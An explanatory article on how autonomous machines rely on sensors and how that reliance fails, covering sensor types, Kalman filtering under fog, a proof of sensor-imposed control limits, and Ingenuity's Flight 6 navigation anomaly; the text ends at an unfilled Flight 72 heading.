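# How AI systems depend on sensor data in unstructured environments, and how that dependence fails

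## Why machines in open settings depend on their sensors

A sensor turns a physical quantity, such as light, distance or acceleration, into data a computer can use. Robots, self-driving cars and drones carry several kinds. Outside a factory or laboratory, most of the information such a machine has about its situation comes from its sensors. Its software uses this data to estimate where the machine is and what surrounds it, then chooses the next movement based on that estimate. If the data is missing or wrong, the movement can be wrong too, even when every other part works as designed.

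### Structured and unstructured environments

An industrial arm in a fenced cell needs very little sensing. Engineers bolt it to the floor, fixtures hold every part in the same spot, and the fence keeps people out, so the arm can replay stored movements thousands of times without having to find the part. "Parts are all in a given place," the roboticist Ken Goldberg says in Fast Company's *Why it’s so hard for robots to get a grip*, and engineers can focus on making the repetitions precise.

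An unstructured environment is a setting that nobody arranged for the machine and whose contents nobody can list in advance, such as a public road, a forest or the surface of Mars. A vehicle on a public road has to measure where things are before it can steer or brake, because no stored movement can allow for a cyclist who pulls out in front of it. The term is a slight exaggeration, since roads have lane markings and most cups have handles, and *How Can Robots Succeed in Unstructured Environments?* argues that successful robots exploit such regularities. But the same paper names perception as one of the key challenges, because a robot in these settings must keep gathering information and checking whether its actions worked.

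*Probabilistic Robotics* (Thrun, Burgard and Fox, 2006), a widely used textbook, describes three successive approaches to how much a robot should rely on its sensors. Planning software from the mid-1970s onwards assumed a full and accurate model of the robot and its surroundings. In the mid-1980s, a rival school abandoned models and let sensor readings control the robot directly. A six-legged robot named Genghis walked over rugged ground this way, but the method suited only simple tasks, where the current reading was enough to choose the right action. The probabilistic approach, which emerged in the mid-1990s, uses both models and sensors and treats each as incomplete. Thrun (2000), in *Probabilistic Algorithms in Robotics*, based this approach on the conjecture that a robot that represents its own uncertainty and acts accordingly will do better than one that does not.

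### The sensing loop

The state is the set of facts about the machine and its surroundings that matter for its next action. For a car, these include its own position and speed, the positions of other road users, and whether a sensor has broken. The observation is the set of sensor readings at a given moment, and it never captures the whole state. To infer the state from observations, the machine needs a sensor model, which is an assumption about how observations relate to the state, including how noisy they are. The state estimator uses this model to turn past and present observations into a best guess of the state.

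As a delivery robot drives along a pavement towards a parked van, its estimator predicts the gap between them by subtracting the distance the wheels have just covered from its last estimate. A range sensor then measures the gap. The estimator uses the sensor model to calculate how far to shift the prediction towards the measurement, and passes the result to a planner, the software that picks the next movement. The motors carry out that movement, the gap changes, and the loop repeats.

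Wheels slip and motors are imprecise, so each movement makes a robot's estimate of its position less certain, while each measurement normally makes it more certain. Some planners take this into account when choosing a route. Thrun and colleagues describe a method called coastal navigation, in which a robot takes a longer route close to the walls of a building instead of cutting across open floor. Its sensors have something to measure near the walls, so it is more likely to reach its destination.

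The planner has no information about its surroundings except the estimate built from sensor data. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, point out that decision-making software has to treat this estimate as the truth, so a correct decision rule can still produce unsafe behaviour when the estimate is wrong. Sensors also limit how well any controller can perform, whatever its rule. Even small faults can make behaviour unsafe. Iqbal, Massoud and Noureldin (2026), in *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*, calculate that at 30 m/s a timing error of ten milliseconds misplaces an object by 0.3 m. A one-degree error in aligning a camera with a lidar shifts an object 100 m away by 1.75 m.

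### What each sensor measures

A camera measures the brightness and colour of the light that falls on each pixel, so it is well suited to detecting signs, traffic lights and lane markings. It does not measure distance or speed, which software has to infer from a second camera's viewpoint or from cues such as apparent size. Iqbal and colleagues warn that a neural network can give a wrong depth with high confidence and no outward sign of the error. Darkness, glare, fog and a dirty lens degrade the image. LED traffic lights also flicker faster than the eye can follow, so a short exposure can fall in the off phase and make a lit lamp look dark.

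Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Light covers about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so a pulse that comes back after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 m, and the object is 30 m away. Pulses in many directions build up a cloud of accurately placed points. Lidar does not detect the colour of a traffic light. The common pulsed type also does not measure speed directly, although a newer type that sends a continuous sweep of frequencies does. A mirror can deflect the whole pulse away from the sensor, and a black surface can absorb it.

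Fog degrades lidar in two ways. Droplets weaken the pulse on the way out and the echo on the way back, and they also return their own echo. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, models both effects. The echo from an object at distance R shrinks by the factor exp(−2αR), where α represents the density of the fog. Where the droplets' echo is stronger than the object's, the simulator replaces the object's point with a false point nearer the sensor. In the dataset's densest fog, with visibility of about 50 m, the formula makes the echo from an object 25 m away a twentieth as strong as in clear air. Signal processing adds to the loss. According to *Fog-FWL* (2026), a dataset that keeps the full shape of each echo, the conventional method of picking out peaks discards most object returns in dense fog.

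Radar sends out radio waves, in cars mostly at 76 to 81 GHz, and measures the distance to whatever reflects them. It also uses the shift in frequency to measure how fast the object is approaching or receding. It works in the dark, and fog hardly affects it. Radar is poor at resolving direction. Iqbal and colleagues cite a production unit with an angular resolution of roughly one degree, which at a distance of 100 m is 1.75 m, about the width of a car. Radar also barely detects motion across its beam, so a pedestrian crossing at right angles seems to have almost no speed. Reflections off nearby surfaces can make it detect objects that are not there, and radars on other vehicles interfere with it.

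An inertial measurement unit measures the machine's own acceleration and rotation 100 to 1,000 times a second. It uses no external signal, so fog and darkness do not affect it, but it also gives no information about the surroundings. Software has to calculate position by adding up accelerations to get speed and then speeds to get position, and any constant error adds up too. An accelerometer that reads 0.01 m/s² too high puts the position off by 18 m after one minute and 72 m after two, so another sensor has to correct the drift.

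A satellite navigation receiver measures the arrival times of radio signals from at least four satellites and computes its position from them. Under open sky, a standard receiver is accurate to 2–5 m, and correction methods can bring that down to centimetres. The receiver does not detect obstacles. Tunnels block the signals. Reflections off tall buildings can be worse, because the longer path adds metres or tens of metres to the measured distance and the reflected signal can still pass the receiver's ordinary quality checks. *A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Matos, Bernardino and colleagues, 2024) notes that other transmitters can also drown out or imitate the signals.

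Engineers fit several sensors because their weaknesses rarely coincide. Sensor fusion combines their data into one estimate, using explicit statistics or a neural network. Viktor (2026), in *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation*, reviewed 65 studies of vehicle sensors and found no sensor that was always best. He also cautions that sensors that work on different physical principles may still share a processor, a power supply or a calibration. When several sensors fail at once for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

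### Weighing a prediction against a reading

The standard way to combine a prediction with a sensor reading is the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced in a 1960 paper. Vehicles still use it and its descendants for tracking and positioning. The filter describes each quantity by a best estimate and a variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. A larger variance means more uncertainty.

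Take the delivery robot again. The prediction puts the van 10 m away, with a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2 m). The sensor reads 12 m, and the sensor model gives that reading a variance of 1. From the two variances the filter computes the gain, a number between 0 and 1:

gain = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

The gain is the fraction of the way that the estimate moves from the prediction to the reading:

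estimate = 10 + 0.8 × (12 − 10) = 11.6 m

new variance = (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8

Combining the prediction and the reading gives an estimate with a standard deviation of about 0.9 m, smaller than that of either one. No other method has a smaller mean squared error if the system is linear, its dynamics are known, and the errors follow a bell-shaped Gaussian curve with the stated variances.

Suppose instead that the van is exactly 10 m away, but fog keeps the echo from returning. Many range finders return their maximum value when they miss an object, so one with a 20 m limit would read 20 m. The sensor model doesn't account for fog and still assumes a variance of 1. The gain is still 0.8, and the estimate becomes 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 18 m, with a calculated standard deviation of 0.9 m. The estimate is wrong by 8 m, nearly nine times that standard deviation.

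The reported uncertainty stays at 0.9 m because the filter calculates the new variance only from the two variances that went in. A wild reading therefore produces the same reported uncertainty as a sensible one. Had the system assumed a variance of 100 for the fogged reading, the gain would have dropped to 4/104, or about 0.04, and the same reading would have given an estimate of about 10.4 m. Most of the harm comes from assuming too small a variance for the faulty reading.

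| Reading | Variance assumed for the reading | Gain | Estimate | Claimed standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 1 | 0.80 | 11.6 m | 0.9 m |
| 20 m (fog, van at 10 m) | 1 | 0.80 | 18.0 m | 0.9 m |
| 20 m (fog, van at 10 m) | 100 | 0.04 | 10.4 m | 2.0 m |
| 12 m | 100 | 0.04 | 10.1 m | 2.0 m |

With a variance of 100, the filter almost ignores a good reading too, as the last row shows, so a permanently high variance would not solve the problem. The right variance depends on the weather, so the system needs some way to assess the weather. Fog can also push the error in the other direction, as with the false near points in *FogDrive*'s model. A false reading of 3 m would pull the estimate to 4.4 m and could stop the robot unnecessarily.

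A system can use the filter's own variances to test the reading. If those variances were right, the difference between reading and prediction would have a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, or a standard deviation of 2.2 m. A difference of 10 m is about four and a half times that, which should happen less than once in 100,000 readings, so the system can reject the reading. But it has to do so immediately. Suppose the filter accepts the reading, the robot stands still, and the sensor returns 20 m again. The second reading is only 2 m from the current estimate of 18 m, so it passes the test. The update then makes the estimate worse, moving it to 18.9 m, while reducing its standard deviation to 0.7 m.

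Under the standard update, a single bad reading can make the estimate wrong by any amount, as *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) proves. With a gain of 0.8, every extra metre of error in the reading adds 0.8 m to the error in the estimate. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) attributes this to the Gaussian curve, which gives very little probability to large errors. The filter therefore shifts the estimate until its remaining gap from the reading looks like ordinary noise. Methods that reduce the weight of outlying readings limit the error, but they can also discount a surprising reading that is right, for instance when somebody has just stepped in front of the robot. *Robust Ensemble Kalman Filtering Under Observation Noise Misspecification* (Reimann and Reich, 2026) found in simulations of target tracking and chaotic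 systems that robustness to outliers trades off against the stability of the filter.

A more realistic sensor model also helps. Thrun and colleagues collected 10,000 sonar readings and 10,000 laser readings from a robot in an office, where the true distance was about 3 m and the maximum range was 5 m. Most readings were close to 3 m, but the sonar quite often returned its maximum, and the laser, though more accurate, occasionally gave false distances. So their model adds three possibilities to the Gaussian curve: a short reading because a person has walked into the beam, a maximum reading because the sensor has missed the object, and an unexplained random reading. An estimator with such a model could treat a 20 m reading from a sensor with a 20 m limit as a probable miss.

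### Incomplete sensing, misleading sensing and the failure to notice

The fogged range finder is an example of misleading sensing, in which the observation indicates a false state, whether by accident or because someone intended it. In incomplete sensing, the observation may be correct but lacks information that the task needs. Thrun and colleagues give the example of a robot in a corridor with three identical doors. The robot has a map but no record of its starting point. When it correctly detects a door, it could be at any of the three, so a probabilistic estimator treats all three locations as possible. After the robot moves and detects another door, the estimator can use the distance covered to identify one location as by far the most likely.

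When sensor data is incomplete, a machine can usually fix the problem by collecting more. It can move, look from another side, or use a sensor that measures the missing quantity. But if the data is misleading, more data from the same source can make the error worse, as the second reading of 20 m did.

Both do the most damage when the system fails to notice them. Software that keeps all three possible positions gives the planner a reason to slow down, but if it picks one door and drops the others, the robot acts on a position that is probably false, without any warning. Molloy and McDermid call the result a "hazardous internal system state", in which the system's model of its surroundings or of itself differs significantly from reality. Iqbal and colleagues sketch how the one-degree misalignment between camera and lidar could cause such a state. In their hypothetical scenario, the software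 matches a pedestrian in the image with the wrong lidar points, the tracking stage underestimates the uncertainty in the pedestrian's position, and the planner accepts a gap that is too risky. The scenario shows how an error can pass through several stages that each appear to work.

Degradation detection is a system's check on whether its sensors still work well enough to rely on. It is difficult because different causes can produce the same symptom. In one of Viktor's examples, sparse lidar returns may come from a dark or distant object, rain, a partly blocked window or failing hardware, and each calls for a different response. He adds that most datasets record how difficult a scene is but not the sensor's health, so software may register low confidence without indicating why. Gadd's *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour* describes a partial solution, a system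 that uses radar data alone to detect when its estimate of the vehicle's motion is failing and correct it. Satellite navigation has a more established method, in which receivers can compare redundant signals, exclude the one that does not fit and compute a bound on the remaining position error. Iqbal and colleagues propose similar tests between different types of sensor, such as comparing a camera's list of objects with a lidar's.

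### Operational design domain and fallback

Engineers can also restrict the conditions in which a machine works. Its operational design domain is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it has approval to operate. For a robotaxi, that might mean certain streets in one city, up to a certain speed, and no heavy snow. These limits restore some of the control that a fence provides in a factory. When the system can no longer operate normally, it uses a fallback, such as stopping or handing over to a person.

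The degree of automation, which the engineering body SAE grades from Level 0 to Level 5, determines who carries out the fallback. Up to Level 2, the driver must supervise constantly and step in when needed. At Level 3, the driver may attend to other things but must take over on request. A Level 4 vehicle must reach a safe condition on its own, and it drives only within its operational design domain. Level 5 would remove that limit.

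Both safeguards depend on the same sensors whose failures they are meant to contain. Excluding dense fog from the operating domain helps only if the vehicle, or someone monitoring it, can tell that the fog is dense. A fallback starts only after part of the system detects a problem, and an estimate of 18 m with a standard deviation of 0.9 m gives no reason to stop, even if it is wrong. Viktor found direct evidence on how well individual components perceive in degraded conditions, but mainly partial experimental support for vehicles that restrict their own operation or stop safely when their sensors deteriorate.

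## A proof that sensors limit what any controller can achieve

Better software could have avoided most of the fogged range finder's error, but no software can extract information that a task needs from a reading that lacks it. In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) proved a numerical limit on how well any controller can perform a given task with a given sensor. The dispute over camera-only driving partly motivated their work, though they computed no limit for driving.

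Earlier limits of this kind applied to particular problems. For example, a robot that keeps moving through a forest of randomly placed trees above a critical speed will eventually hit one. The 2022 theorem applies to any task with a bounded numerical score. It holds for every controller, from a Kalman filter attached to a planner to a neural network with billions of parameters, and for any amount of computing power.

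### Building the bound

A robot in state s receives an observation o, chooses an action a and earns a reward r between 0 and 1. If the task can only succeed or fail, the average reward is the probability of success. A policy is any rule that turns observations into actions.

The bound depends on two quantities. One is R⊥, the best average reward available to a robot that does not look. Such a robot has to commit to an action in advance, so R⊥ is the reward of the best single action, averaged over all the states the robot might be in:

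R⊥ = max over a of E[r(s, a)]

The other is the mutual information between observation and state, which measures how much a reading reduces uncertainty about the state on average:

I(o; s) = E[ln(p(o | s) / p(o))]

Here p(o | s) is the sensor model, the probability of reading o in state s, and p(o) is the overall frequency of that reading. A sensor that returns the same mix of readings in every state has zero mutual information. Natural logarithms give mutual information in nats, and learning the result of a fair coin toss provides ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

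Combining the two requires a measure of how far apart two success probabilities are. The theorem can use several such measures. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for probabilities p and q is:

D(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

It is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart. The inverse divergence starts from q and a budget c, and returns the largest p whose divergence from q is no more than c. The theorem uses R⊥ as the starting point and the mutual information as the budget:

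best average reward ≤ the largest p for which D(p‖R⊥) ≤ I(o; s)

Majumdar and colleagues call the right-hand side the task-relevant information potential. It never decreases when the sensor becomes more informative or when the task becomes easier to do without sensing.

### An obstacle on the left or the right

Suppose an obstacle is equally likely to be on the robot's left or right, and the robot succeeds if it steers to the other side. Its sensor names the correct side 80% of the time. Without looking, the robot succeeds half the time, so R⊥ is 0.5. The mutual information is:

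I = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.193 nats

D(0.8‖0.5) is the same expression, so the largest p within the budget is 0.8. A robot that always acts on its sensor's reading succeeds 80% of the time, which reaches the limit, so no software could do better. An older formula, the generalised Fano inequality, gives a looser limit of about 0.86 here. Majumdar and colleagues showed that their limit is always at least as tight.

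If the sensor stays the same but the obstacle is on the left 90% of the time, a robot that always steers right succeeds in 90% of trials, while one that follows the sensor still succeeds in only 80%. In 100 trials the sensor will read "right" about 26 times, and in about 18 of those the obstacle is actually on the left, so the best policy is to ignore the sensor. The same sensor that limits the robot to 80% on the first task allows 90% on the second because the second task requires so little sensing.

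| Situation | Success without looking | Mutual information (nats) | Bound | Best possible success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right equally likely | 0.50 | 0.193 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Obstacle on the left 90% of the time | 0.90 | 0.073 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Equally likely, and the sensor also reads the obstacle's colour | 0.50 | 0.886 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The second row shows that the bound can be loose. In the third row, the obstacle is equally likely to be red or blue, and the sensor always reads the colour correctly. Colour has no effect on success, but it adds 0.693 nats and pushes the bound up to 1. The formula counts all information about the state, whether or not the task needs it, so engineers must leave irrelevant facts out of the state to get a useful number. A low bound can therefore prove that a sensor is inadequate, but the formula can't prove that a sensor is good enough.

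### Why the bound holds for every policy

The proof compares the robot with an imaginary copy that runs the same policy in the same surroundings but receives random observations that are independent of the state. The copy can do no better than a robot without sensors, so its average reward cannot exceed R⊥.

The two robots differ only in where their observations come from. Processing observations through a policy cannot make their probability distributions easier to tell apart, a result known as the data processing inequality. The divergence between the two robots' average rewards therefore cannot exceed the average divergence between real and random observations. If the generator produces each reading with its overall frequency p(o), that average equals the mutual information I(o; s). The real robot's average reward then diverges by at most I(o; s) from that of the robot with random observations,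 which is no greater than R⊥. The argument holds for any policy, regardless of how it works or how engineers designed it.

For a task with many time steps, the algorithm computes the bound backwards, starting from the last step. At each step, it finds the highest total reward for a robot that ignores the current sensor reading but may use later ones. This total is the reward of the best immediate action plus the bound already found for the remaining steps. The algorithm scales the total to lie between 0 and 1, applies the inverse divergence with the mutual information of the current reading, and scales the result back. The value at the first step is an upper bound on the total reward any controller can achieve over the whole task.

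The information in a reading depends on where the robot's earlier actions may have taken it, so the algorithm has to go through every possible sequence of actions. Nine possible actions at each of five steps make 59,049 sequences, and 50 steps would make about 5 × 10⁴⁷, which is why the multi-step tests were short.

### Three tests

The best possible score is at least as high as any working controller's score and no higher than the bound. Majumdar and colleagues compared controllers' scores with the bound in three simulated problems.

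The lava problem is a standard puzzle in planning under uncertainty. Five cells stand in a row, with the goal in the third and lava in the fifth. The robot starts in any cell except the lava and moves left or right for five time steps. It earns 1 for each step at the goal, 0 in the lava and 0.1 elsewhere, and it cannot leave the goal or the lava. Moving left, right and right again reaches the goal from every starting cell, so a robot without sensors can earn an average total of 3.425. Perfect sensing would raise that only to 4.1.

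When the sensor returned purely random cells, the algorithm gave a limit of 3.5, which is 0.075 above the blind score. The two should be equal for a useless sensor in exact arithmetic, so the difference is probably numerical. For better sensors, the researchers compared the bound with the exact optimum, and their plot shows a modest gap. The bound took about 0.2 seconds to compute and the optimum about 20. The tightest standard bound used total variation as its measure of divergence for poor sensors and the Neyman χ² divergence for better ones.

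In the second problem, a robot moves along the ground to stay under a falling ball. The ball is equally likely to drift left or right, so no fixed plan works well. The comparison controller combined a Kalman filter with a planner that repeatedly recalculates the next few moves. As noise increased, its reward and the bound declined in a similar way, and the reward stayed below the bound. The paper plots the gap between them without stating its size. With a noiseless sensor, the controller scored higher than the limit for a sensor whose typical position error was 0.5 m, so no controller using the noisier sensor could match that score.

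The third problem is closer to real driving or flight. Six cylinders stand at random positions about a metre ahead, and the robot uses a depth sensor to choose one of ten paths. The sensor model includes random error and missed obstacles, as in the fogged reading of 20 m. A trained neural network and a simple planner both stayed below the limit at every noise level. The paper again shows the size of the gap only in a plot.

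With a five-ray sensor, no controller can avoid a collision more than 79% of the time, a limit the researchers calculated with 95% confidence. A neural network using 50 rays succeeded about 86% of the time. That exceeds the five-ray limit, so the 50-ray sensor is better for this task, whatever software anyone writes for the five-ray one. Older methods ranked sensors by whether one could reproduce the other's output, so they could not compare most pairs.

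### When the sensor model is wrong

The calculation requires p(o | s), the probability of each reading o in each state s, and the probability of each starting state. Engineers can specify both for a simulated corridor. On a public road, they would need to know how often fog, glare or a dirty lens occurs and how each changes the readings, and they rarely do.

An error in the assumed sensor accuracy can make the limit too high or too low. Suppose fog lowers the left-or-right sensor's accuracy from 80% to 60%. The limit of 0.8 remains true but is far too high, because the robot can now achieve only 0.6. If the sensor is actually right 90% of the time, a robot that follows its readings will exceed the 0.8 limit. Majumdar and colleagues suggest searching a family of plausible sensor models for the one with the lowest bound, but they leave this to future work.

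A sensor that reports the wrong side 80% of the time has the same mutual information as one that reports the right side 80% of the time, so the bound on success is again 0.8. A robot designed for this fault can reach the bound by doing the opposite of what the readings indicate, but a robot that follows the readings succeeds only 20% of the time. The theorem limits the best policy for the true sensor model, and a deployed robot may have been built for a different model.

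### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

The original method also requires bounded rewards and a finite number of actions. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle* (Pacelli and Theodorou, 2026) removes both restrictions. It uses costs instead of rewards, so its result is a lower bound on the cost any controller can achieve, and it shows that the 2022 bound is a special case.

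Pacelli and Theodorou also corrected how the earlier method measures information. That method calculates mutual information for a robot that acts without feedback and may drift over a wide range of states. A good controller keeps the robot near its target, which reduces the information the sensor can provide. The earlier method therefore overestimates that information, most of all when feedback works well. In the corrected method, a low cost implies a narrow range of states, which limits the information, which in turn raises the minimum cost. The algorithm finds the one cost that satisfies all these relationships.

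One test used a simulated car following a figure of eight, with a sensor that measured position but not heading. At low sensor noise, the new bound was about 10% of a working controller's cost. Without the correction, the bound was negative and therefore useless, because costs cannot be negative. On a simpler problem with a known optimum, the new bound was over half the optimal cost at a sensor error of about 2 and over 80% at about 10. But the state in that problem strays only about 0.3 from its target even without control, so a sensor with an error of 2 is close to useless. The method is still weakest for good sensors, and it still assumes a known sensor model with Gaussian noise.

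In related work, *Finite Reliability Representations* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) separates the loss caused by sensor noise from the loss caused by a controller that treats similar situations as identical. It proves a limit on the second loss and points out that high uncertainty is harmless if it does not change the best action. For example, when the sensor reads "right" for the obstacle that is usually on the left, there is still a 69% chance that the obstacle is on the left, so the robot should steer right anyway. *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (2025) examines the prior question of whether a task can even be expressed in terms of what the sensors report.

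### Telling a sensor limit from a software limit

A drop in performance after sensor data deteriorates does not show that the robot has reached a sensor limit. Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026), in *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, trained simulated robot arms to pick up a cube using colour images and depth measurements. Complete depth data raised the success rate by about ten percentage points over colour alone, and most of that gain remained when the noise was 20 times the real camera's. The gain disappeared when values were missing from about a sixth of the wrist camera's image.

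Filling the gaps from neighbouring pixels and marking them as valid restored most of the benefit. Filling adds no new measurement, so by the data processing inequality it cannot raise the theoretical limit. Most of the lost performance must therefore have come from how the trained software handled incomplete data. Rasool and colleagues traced the loss to the map that marks missing pixels, which led the software to ignore depth.

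In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect when general-purpose AI models controlled a simulated arm. Without depth data or camera calibration, success fell from 82.8% to 75.8% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and from 51.6% to 10.7% with the weaker Claude Haiku 5.5. Opus compensated by calculating depth from several camera views and estimating the calibration from images taken at known gripper positions, although it needed about 54% more model calls per attempt. Its score shows that the remaining sensors allow a success rate of at least about 76%, so Haiku's result alone is not evidence that those sensors were inadequate.

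## The Mars helicopter Ingenuity: wrong timestamps and featureless sand

NASA's Ingenuity, a helicopter weighing 1.8 kg, made the first powered flight on another planet in April 2021. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built it, planned up to five test flights over 30 days, but Ingenuity flew 72 times in almost three years. On Flight 6, the navigation software received misleading data, good camera images with the wrong times attached, and the helicopter swung back and forth correcting errors that did not exist. On Flight 72, the same camera provided incomplete data because the sand below had too little texture for the software to track, and the helicopter broke its rotor blades, most likely in a hard landing.

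### How Ingenuity navigated

Communication between Earth and Mars takes at least five minutes, as *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed* (2025) notes, so nobody could steer the helicopter in flight. Engineers uploaded a list of waypoints beforehand. Ben Pipenberg, who led the engineering work at JPL's partner AeroVironment, told Inside Unmanned Systems (*Inside the Ingenuity Helicopter*) that the aircraft made no navigation decisions on board and only followed this path. It still needed a constant estimate of its own motion because, like almost all helicopters, it was unstable without active control. Mars has neither satellite navigation nor a magnetic field strong enough for a compass.

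*Flight Control System for NASA's Mars Helicopter*, by Grip, Lam and colleagues, describes a set of small commercial sensors, most developed for mobile phones and light drones.

| Sensor | What it measured | Readings per second | When the software used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertial measurement unit | Acceleration and rotation | 1,600 and 3,200 | Throughout the flight |
| Laser rangefinder | Distance to the ground | 50 | Above about 1 m |
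| Navigation camera | Black-and-white images of the ground | 30 | Above about 1 m |
| Inclinometer | Tilt | Averaged over a short period | Before takeoff only |

The software reduced the inertial data to 500 readings a second and added them up to update the helicopter's position, velocity and tilt. A controller adjusted the rotor blades at the same rate. Because the inertial estimate drifted, a Kalman filter corrected it with data from the rangefinder and the camera.

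The software picked out corner-like points with strong contrast in the camera image, such as the edges of pebbles. It divided the image into nine tiles and kept up to 28 points in each, for a maximum of 252. In later images, it searched for the small patch of pixels around each point and calculated where that patch should appear if the estimate of the helicopter's motion was right. The filter used the difference between the calculated and observed locations to correct its estimates of position, velocity and tilt. As patches left the field of view, the software chose new ones.

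Converting a shift in pixels into a distance on the ground requires knowing how far away the ground is. Ingenuity's software treated the ground as a flat plane of known slope. This saved computing power but restricted the helicopter to fairly level terrain, where heights varied by no more than about a tenth of the flight height.

All of this was classical computer vision, in which programmers write the rules for finding and matching points instead of training a model on data. A learned model may find usable points where such rules fail. However, *Not Losing Your Way* (D'Angelo, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a study of drones in tunnels and corridors, points out that learned feature extraction is still limited by the visual information available.

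### How one degree of tilt becomes a hard landing

The accelerometers in a hovering helicopter measure the upward push of the rotors, which balances gravity. Gravity on Mars is 38% of Earth's, or about 3.73 m/s². If the software's estimate of "up" is wrong by one degree, it treats a small part of that push as sideways acceleration:

false acceleration = 3.73 × sin 1° ≈ 0.065 m/s²

Without corrections from the camera, the error accumulates. After 12 seconds:

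velocity error = 0.065 × 12 ≈ 0.8 m/s

position error = ½ × 0.065 × 12² ≈ 4.7 m

Because of this error, the helicopter drifts sideways at 0.8 m/s if the controller holds the estimated sideways velocity at zero. JPL designed the landing gear for a sideways speed of at most 0.5 m/s, and with a one-degree tilt error the drift would exceed that limit in less than eight seconds. When the camera is working, a new image arrives every thirtieth of a second, and the same tilt error adds only about 0.002 m/s between images.

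The camera could not remove all drift because it measured movement relative to earlier images, so small errors in horizontal position and heading built up over a flight. Shortly before each touchdown, the helicopter stored an image that engineers could compare with known terrain to find where it had landed. Position errors mattered less than velocity errors because the controller needed an accurate velocity to keep the helicopter stable.

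### Flight 6: good images with wrong timestamps

On 22 May 2021, Ingenuity climbed to 10 m and flew southwest at 4 m/s on a 150 m leg. According to NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by chief pilot Håvard Grip, a glitch in image delivery lost a single frame about 54 seconds into the flight, and every later image arrived with an inaccurate timestamp. The software used the timestamp to predict what each image should show, so it compared each image with a prediction for the wrong moment.

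Grip does not give the size of the timing error, but an error of one frame (a thirtieth of a second) illustrates the effect. At 4 m/s, the helicopter travels 13 cm in that time. Points on the ground would therefore appear 13 cm from their predicted places even if the motion estimate was perfect, and the filter would wrongly change the estimate. From a height of 10 m, this shift also looks much like a tilt of 0.8 degrees. A false correction to the tilt then produces a false acceleration, as in the calculation above.

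A late timestamp causes an error only when the camera is moving. Each false correction made the controller tilt the helicopter and change its speed, which altered the mismatch in the next image. Ingenuity sped up, slowed down and rocked back and forth for the rest of the flight. Its sensors recorded roll and pitch swings of more than 20 degrees and spikes in power consumption.

The software checked for bad matches by discarding points whose movement did not fit the pattern formed by the others. This works when a few patches have matched the wrong pebble, but a wrong timestamp shifts all the points together, so each still fits the pattern and passes the check. Extra images could not average out the error because their timestamps were all wrong too.

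Ingenuity still landed within about 5 m of its target. Grip gives two main reasons. The engineers had designed the controller with a large stability margin, so it could tolerate considerable errors, including timing errors, before the helicopter went out of control. The rotors, actuators and power supply also handled the extra demand.

The other reason was that the software ignored the camera at the end of every descent. In the design that Grip and colleagues describe, it stopped using the camera and the rangefinder at an estimated height of 1 m, because they were concerned that dust might interfere with both sensors and that a sudden correction might make the software register a touchdown too early. On Flight 6, this also kept the software from using the wrongly timed images. The helicopter stopped rocking, levelled out and touched down at its normal speed. Inertial data alone was accurate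 enough for the final metre, which takes about a second at a descent rate of 1 m/s. In that time, a one-degree tilt error adds only 0.065 m/s of sideways speed.

According to NASA's *Flight 8 Success, Software Updates, and Next Steps* (2021), the team suspected that capturing 13-megapixel photographs with the separate colour camera had overloaded the processor and caused it to drop a navigation image. This would be an example of the risk Viktor describes, in which sensors that seem independent share a processor. The team took no colour photographs on Flights 7 and 8, then prepared an update to detect and correct wrong timestamps.

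That fix worked until Flight 53 in 2023, as Labroots' *NASA Mars Helicopter's Short Hop Provides Data* reports. The images again failed to line up with the inertial data, but this time the mismatch triggered a program named LAND_NOW, which landed the helicopter early. JPL's *NASA's Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Flies Again After Unscheduled Landing* explains that the program covered a few dozen abnormal situations. Landing was the only fallback because Ingenuity could not switch off its controller and wait, and its battery allowed only short flights. Landing early was also risky, because the ground below might be worse than the planned site.

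### Replacing the inclinometer

The inclinometer failed during the Martian winter of 2022, when Ingenuity no longer had enough energy to keep itself warm at night and its internal temperature was falling to about −80 °C. The inclinometer's two accelerometers measured the direction of gravity before takeoff to give the navigation software a starting estimate of tilt. An error in that estimate would have caused the software to calculate a false acceleration from the start of the flight.

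The inertial measurement unit also contained accelerometers, which could measure tilt on the ground, as the failed inclinometer had. NASA's *Keeping Our Sense of Direction* describes a software patch that intercepted the inclinometer's meaningless data and substituted values calculated from the inertial unit. The new values arrived in the same format, so the navigation software needed no other change. The team had prepared the patch before Ingenuity reached Mars, in case the inclinometer failed, and expected the substituted values to be somewhat less accurate but good enough for a safe takeoff. On the next flight, Flight 29, the helicopter covered 179 m in just over a minute, according to Space Explored's *Ingenuity makes flight 29 after fixing a dead sensor* (2022).

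The substitution worked because two sensors could measure the same quantity when the software needed it. During flight, the accelerometers also measured the push of the rotors, so they no longer gave the direction of gravity directly. The camera had no such substitute, because the rangefinder measured height and nothing else on board measured sideways velocity independently of the inertial unit.

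### Flight 72: too little to track

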